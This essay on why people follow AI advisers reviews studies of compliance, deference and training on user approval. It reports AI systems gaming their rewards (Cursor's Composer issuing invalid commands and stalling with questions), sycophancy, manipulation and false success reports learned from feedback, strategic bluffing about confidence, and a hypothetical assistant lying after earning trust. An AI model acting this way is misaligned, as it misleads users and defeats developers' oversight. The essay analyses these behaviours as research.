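The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the differences are probably due to the type of conversation. Giving the assistant personal details had a small effect, perhaps because its advice then suited people better. But the researchers didn't vary the assistant's accuracy or tell anyone how many others had followed its advice, so we can't tell from the trial whether either mattered. They also didn't include a group that received advice from a human.

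The figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers or may have already planned to do what the assistant suggested. But people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so probably not all of them had planned to do it already.

Luettgau and colleagues found that people were not reliably less likely to follow an AI assistant's advice when the stakes were higher. The researchers used language models to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed more than 60% of the high-stakes advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the assistant recommended.

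The advice had no measurable lasting benefit compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, and by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People who followed either kind of advice may already have been more motivated to change their lives. In every group, about 6–8% of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

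A newcomer who used the compliance rule would therefore prefer the assistant that discussed personal problems, since about 76% of people followed its advice, compared with 60% for the one that discussed hobbies. Yet after a few weeks, well-being was no different between the two groups of users. Well-being is only one measure, and the benefits of career advice in particular may take longer to appear, but these findings show that a compliance record can be a poor guide to results.

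The trial can't show how people would respond to a malicious assistant. A separate program checked every message and replaced any that looked dangerous. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

*Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), from the price-comparison company Uswitch, reports that 18% of people in the UK, and 40% of Generation Z, have made a personal decision based only on a chatbot's advice. Of those who use AI for personal advice, 48% trust it at least as much as a friend or relative. Uswitch also estimates that wrong advice from chatbots has harmed more than five million people in the UK. These figures don't show why people relied on a chatbot alone. They might have found it reliable, heard that everyone uses it, or had nobody else to ask.

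### Whether following becomes a habit

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. This is consistent with the idea that following an assistant makes people more likely to follow it again. However, people who find the advice useful are also more likely to become experienced users, and practice may teach them to ask questions that get better answers. The association was weak, and its uncertainty range only just excluded zero.

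In an earlier trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (2024), telling people about the risks of AI did not change their trust in it. The team concluded that exposure to a chatbot changes attitudes more than knowledge does. But people can use a chatbot without following its advice, so this result doesn't show whether attitudes change because people get into the habit of following it or because they become familiar with it.

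An invented example shows how a habit could keep itself going. An assistant's answers are right 90% of the time, and a user starts by checking all of them. After each answer that brings no bad surprise, whether or not she checked it, her chance of checking the next one falls by a twentieth of its value. If she catches an error, she goes back to checking everything. Each time she starts afresh, the chance that she never catches another error is

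(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.95) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.95²) × … ≈ 0.13.

On average she catches about seven errors before this happens, and after that she accepts every mistake the assistant makes. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, there is an 82% chance that she never catches an error. A more accurate assistant therefore makes her careless sooner. After 60 answers without a surprise, she checks fewer than one in twenty, so an assistant steering toward a particular outcome could probably give her an answer that serves it without her noticing.

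Her mistake is to count an answer as right when she accepted it without checking. If she relaxed only after checking an answer and finding it correct, the gaps between her checks would still grow, but she would always catch another error eventually.

To find out whether people have habits like this, an experimenter would have to control whether they follow the assistant while keeping their knowledge of its accuracy the same. Two groups could see the same 20 questions, advice and correct answers. The first group would have to enter the assistant's answer each time, while the second wrote down its own answers before seeing the advice. If the first group later accepted more faulty answers from the assistant, habit would be the likely reason. None of the studies described here does this.

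### Deference in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of excessive deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations and identify those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values.

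Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might badly distort a user's beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts the rate for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. Moderate cases were more common, especially in conversations about personal decisions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

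These estimates are rough. The language model that graded the conversations came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could often have rated a mild case as moderate.

Some users handed decisions over to Claude. They asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent the message it drafted, and came back for the next one. A few asked whether to shower or eat first. Others told Claude that it knew better than they did, or called it "Master". Among conversations that already carried at least a moderate risk, signs of actual harm were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority. But these users may have been in trouble before they started to defer. About a quarter of those who depended heavily on Claude had no working support from other people, and may have kept asking it because they had nobody else.

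The adviser in the hand-worked example could win trust with easy requests and then ask for more. Sharma and colleagues found that in most conversations where users handed over their actions, they returned for help with the next decision but didn't hand over increasingly important ones. A substantial number of conversations did escalate. This is only weak evidence against gradual steering, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and couldn't have seen someone become more obedient over several months.

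Conversations that distorted users' beliefs usually escalated, often because Claude followed the user's lead. A user would suggest that relatives or the government were spying on him, Claude would agree, and he would build on its answer. He could end up with dangerous beliefs without following any recommendation, so a record of which recommendations he followed would not show this kind of influence.

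Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share carrying at least a moderate risk grew over that period. The researchers suggest that people may have become more comfortable asking Claude for advice as they used it more, which would fit a growing habit. But the models also changed, and the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed too. The data can't show which of these explains the trend.

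Users gave conversations with at least a moderate risk a higher share of thumbs up than average at the time. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. It remained above average when they had visibly adopted a false belief. Users seem to have rated Claude lower for harm they noticed, while those it had misled still approved of it.

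## AI assistants as advisers that gain from being followed

The diner owner has an obvious reason to send Susan and Roberto to his own tables. An AI assistant has less obvious reasons to want its advice followed, but its developer can profit when users follow it. A company that charges for each task earns more if users give the assistant more work, and one that sells subscriptions earns more if they keep coming back.

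An assistant can also behave as if it gained from being followed because of how its developer trained it. A person who flatters her boss usually has a goal in mind, but a program may flatter its users only because flattering answers scored well in training, and each round of training made such answers more likely. This tendency can exist without any plan behind it. The closest thing such a program has to a target outcome is whatever its training rewards. Changing the scores should weaken a trained tendency, whereas a system pursuing a plan might find another way to carry it out.

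### Training on what users accept

Cursor is a program for writing code. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the feature on her response:

1. The programmer types a character or moves her cursor, and the model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
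2. She accepts the suggestion or carries on without it.
3. The model scores 0.75 if she accepts, −0.25 if she doesn't, and 0 if it showed nothing.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that choices with high scores become more likely and choices with low scores less likely.
5. Cursor sends the new version to users and collects their responses to it, which takes between an hour and a half and two hours. Then the cycle starts again.

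(The real scores also depend on such things as the size of the suggestion.) If p is the chance that she accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore scores best if it shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor does this because unwanted suggestions distract programmers. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of responses to learn from.

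The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they did the same amount of work. The model mainly stopped showing them suggestions they would have rejected. This probably helped them, but it also shows that an adviser can increase the share of its recommendations that people follow by withholding those they would reject.

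Acceptance is a fairly good measure of quality here because Tab is meant to predict what the programmer was about to do, and she knows what that was. It works less well for faults that she can't see. Suppose that programmers accept a correct suggestion 30% of the time, and a neater one with a hidden bug 40% of the time. The correct suggestion gets an average reward of 0.05 and the faulty one 0.15, so training favours the faulty one. Rejections can mislead too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if she has only stopped to think.

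Cursor now uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report two ways the model exploited the scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples containing invalid commands, so Composer began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the scoring to address both problems. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer issued the invalid commands deliberately, but training could produce the same pattern in a program that has no plans.

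They also argue that a model can't cheat real users for long, because people with work to do will object. That should hold for failures that users notice. In a live comparison of versions, Cursor also measured the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code, which rose by 2.28%. This is a better test than immediate acceptance, since some bugs will have had time to appear.

### Training on what users like

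Users can't accept some kinds of advice, such as advice about a marriage, by pressing a key, so developers often train general assistants on approval instead. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards answers with high predicted approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this can turn a slight human preference for sycophancy into a strong tendency in the assistant. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false.

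In a simplified version, an assistant starts out agreeing with a false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. People prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. After training, the odds that the assistant agrees are

0.25 × 1.5^β,

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards approval. The assistant then agrees 36% of the time if β is 2, 65% if it is 5 and 94% if it is 10. An assistant that agreed only once in a thousand times at the start would still agree less than 1% of the time with β at 5, so firm knowledge gives some protection. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop it from increasing. In this example, the penalty would hold the rate at 20%.

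In an early study of such training, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant came to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | Encourage it |
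| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Report a success, or talk them out of the trip |
| Whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Later answers, if they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

In the third case, the assistant gained directly when users did what it encouraged. In another test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from details of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped reporting false successes but steered more users away from booking.

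The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It usually justified harmful advice as being for the user's good, and often expressed a willingness to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as proof of intention, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. They also concede that the third setting in the table is unrealistic. Most of the training covered only one or two exchanges, and conversations of up to ten steps did not make the harm significantly worse, perhaps because the training became unstable. The experiment therefore doesn't show an assistant building trust in order to use it later.

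Meta has since tried a milder version on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The researchers then randomly assigned users to different versions.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
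|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the method maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in a score that predicts expert judgments of helpfulness. A heart also shows that a user liked a message, but not that they followed its advice.

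A much larger case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

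Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI had trusted a record of approval over the judgment of people who had examined the advice, which is close to the mistake a follower makes with the compliance rule. It has since promised to let such judgments block a release even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

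Developers now train assistants on more than human ratings, often adding written principles, but this may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a program that scores answers for use in training. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes gave higher scores to answers that were more likely to distort the user's beliefs or take over her decisions.

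An assistant that aims only at approval is like the useless doctor who prescribes whatever each patient already favours, except that it has no treatment of its own to sell afterwards. It may do harm, and it will build up an excellent record of having its recommendations followed. Someone who wanted a particular outcome and gained control of the assistant could then use that record to bring the outcome about.

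### An agent that earns a fee only if the user delegates

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an AI agent with a more obvious interest in being trusted. A user has a series of tasks, such as pieces of software to write. Before each task, the agent privately learns whether it will find the task easy or hard, and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees.

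Let r be the value of a finished task, e the effort of doing it herself, and c the fee, which is less than e. Doing the task herself always works and gives her r − e. Delegating gives her r − c if the agent succeeds and −c if it fails. The agent gets c either way. She should therefore delegate if the agent's chance of success is above

1 − (e − c)/r.

With invented values of r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, this threshold is 70%. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Her average payoffs are as follows.

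| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does everything herself | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| She believes an honest agent | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| She believes an agent that always reports high confidence | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |

She is worse off with the bluffing agent than with no agent. But she gives the bluffing agent every task and the honest agent only 60% of them, so a newcomer who used the compliance rule would choose the bluffing agent.

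Honest reporting can't last in this model. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would put any failure after a high report down to bad luck, so a bluff would cost the agent nothing. In the last round, when the agent has no future to protect, what she should do depends on what she believes about it:

- **Conditional trust.** She delegates only after a high report. In the example, this makes sense if she thinks the agent is at least 25% likely to be honest. A high report is then at least twice as likely to come from an easy task as from a bluff.
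- **Blind trust.** She delegates whatever the agent reports. This never makes sense in the example, but it can if 90% of tasks are easy and she thinks the agent is at most 82% likely to be honest. If she were surer of its honesty, she would have to treat a low report as a real warning.
- **Distrust.** She never delegates, because too many high reports would be bluffs.

If there is another round to come, a user may stop trusting the agent after a failed bluff. Suppose she delegates only after high reports. If she would keep trusting the agent after a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If she would stop trusting it after a failure but not after a success, the agent bluffs every time only if it values today's fee at more than 70% of the next one, because a bluff on a hard task fails 70% of the time. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. A reputation for honesty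 makes bluffing safer, because the user is more willing to blame a failure on luck.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. In a separate test with real mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chances. Playing the game increased its overconfidence, measured as the gap between its average stated confidence and its accuracy, from about 10 percentage points to 19.

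Arghal and colleagues calculate from the model's bluffing rates that a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because its reports would still do little to help her tell easy tasks from hard ones. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would do worse than with no agent unless more than 64% of agents were of the more capable kind. These calculations represent the user with a formula rather than testing real people, and the game gave the model a reason to bluff. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive, but their experiment doesn't test this.

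### Getting a second opinion

A user might protect herself by asking another assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants a person's final estimate to land on a target and knows that the person may also consult her own AI assistant. She averages her first guess with the advice she receives, weighting each opinion by how much she trusts it.

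Suppose an art dealer wants a collector to value a painting at $100,000. The collector guesses $80,000, and the dealer knows that her assistant would suggest the same. If she weights all opinions equally, the formula gives these results.

| How often she asks her assistant | What the dealer says | Her estimate if she doesn't ask | Her estimate if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $120,000 | $100,000 | |
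| Half the time | $126,000 | $103,000 | $95,000 |
| Always | $140,000 | | $100,000 |

The dealer exaggerates to cancel out the assistant's advice. Whether the collector always asks her assistant or never does, she ends up with exactly the estimate the dealer wants. Her estimate differs from his target only when he can't tell whether she will ask, and the difference grows with her trust in the assistant. A second opinion that the dealer couldn't predict would also hinder him. In the model, the collector takes his figure at face value, but a real collector might grow suspicious of a dealer who said $140,000 when her assistant said $80,000.

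Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. When people saw advice from two AI systems, they gave some weight to both and kept about a third on their own first forecast. When they had to take an extra step to get their personal assistant's advice, some didn't try, and others tried but failed. An adviser in a similar position would therefore have to guess who had heard a second opinion. Exaggerating can also serve an honest purpose, since an adviser in the experiment that exaggerated to offset the personal assistant's errors made people's final forecasts more accurate on average.

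### One assistant with many users

In a coordination game, a second opinion helps only if others will act on it too, unlike a second opinion on a painting, which a collector can use in making up her own mind. An assistant that everyone consults could therefore have far more influence in such a game than one that advises a single person. In its statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

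Having many users doesn't by itself give an assistant authority in Mailath and colleagues' sense. John's friends all hear his suggestion, but people usually consult an assistant in private, and it may give each of them a different answer. An assistant could coordinate its users only if they knew that others were getting compatible advice and expected those others to follow it. A shared calendar assistant that proposed a meeting time to a whole team might meet these conditions.

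When a question has a right answer, sharing an assistant mostly changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a thousand people ask the same question, and any assistant has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If each person used a different assistant and the errors were independent, about a hundred people would be misled, and almost never more than 130. If they all used the same assistant and got the same answer, there would be a 90% chance that nobody was misled and a 10% chance that everybody was. Their agreement, like that of the guru's disciples, would be no extra evidence that the answer was right.

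### Could trust in AI advisers do good?

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that shared advisers could help people act together against great dangers. His main example is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors and progress runs out of control. His argument requires that people trust their AI advisers, that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth, and that people and advisers can trust one another's reasoning. If the danger were real, the advisers would then warn everyone, and each person would know that others were hearing the same warning. A large majority might therefore discover that they all wanted to stop and feel able to say so.

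Goldhaber also imagines governments taking advice from such systems, so that each understands its rivals' position and is less likely to blunder into conflict. But understanding the game isn't always enough. Susan and Roberto fully understand their joint project, and each still does better by slacking. Governments in that position would need something to change the payoffs, such as a reliable way to check that others were keeping an agreement. Goldhaber expects the advisers to help design such checks.

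Goldhaber insists that nobody should build these advisers to promote a particular policy, because deciding the answer in advance would destroy people's trust and their ability to coordinate. People who found out would certainly have a reason to doubt the advice, but an adviser with a known target outcome might still be able to coordinate them, as John does. Goldhaber also warns that advisers might tell each user what they already believe, that companies might build in their own biases, and that people might be unable to tell truthful systems from ones merely advertised as truthful.

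The opposite fear is that an AI adviser could earn trust with years of good advice and then misuse it. For example, a politician's assistant that has been right about budgets, bills and voters might tell her that a long-serving aide is working against her. She has no special reason to doubt this, since many of the assistant's surprising claims have proved true. She has also done worse when she ignored it, and rivals who trust their assistants work faster. If the claim is a lie, the assistant is acting like the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until she has more to gain from a lie than from keeping her reputation.

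An accuracy record might not protect the politician, because the assistant could also control what goes into it. If it summarises her documents and chooses which objections she sees, much of her evidence about the assistant comes from the assistant. A competing system could expose the lie, provided it had access to the facts, wasn't pursuing the same goal, and could get her to listen.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would be disastrous. Human experts already exaggerate the threats in their own fields and let their politics shape their advice, and democracies have survived. Developers are also likely to restrict what their systems may say on the most important questions. It is hard to name a catastrophic decision that an AI adviser could cause but a human adviser could not. The danger may depend less on any special persuasiveness than on whether leaders still understand events well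 enough to question the advice they receive.

A human adviser usually influences only a few leaders, who do most of their own thinking and can ask someone else. A single AI system could advise thousands of officials at once, along with the aides and experts they would ask for a second opinion.
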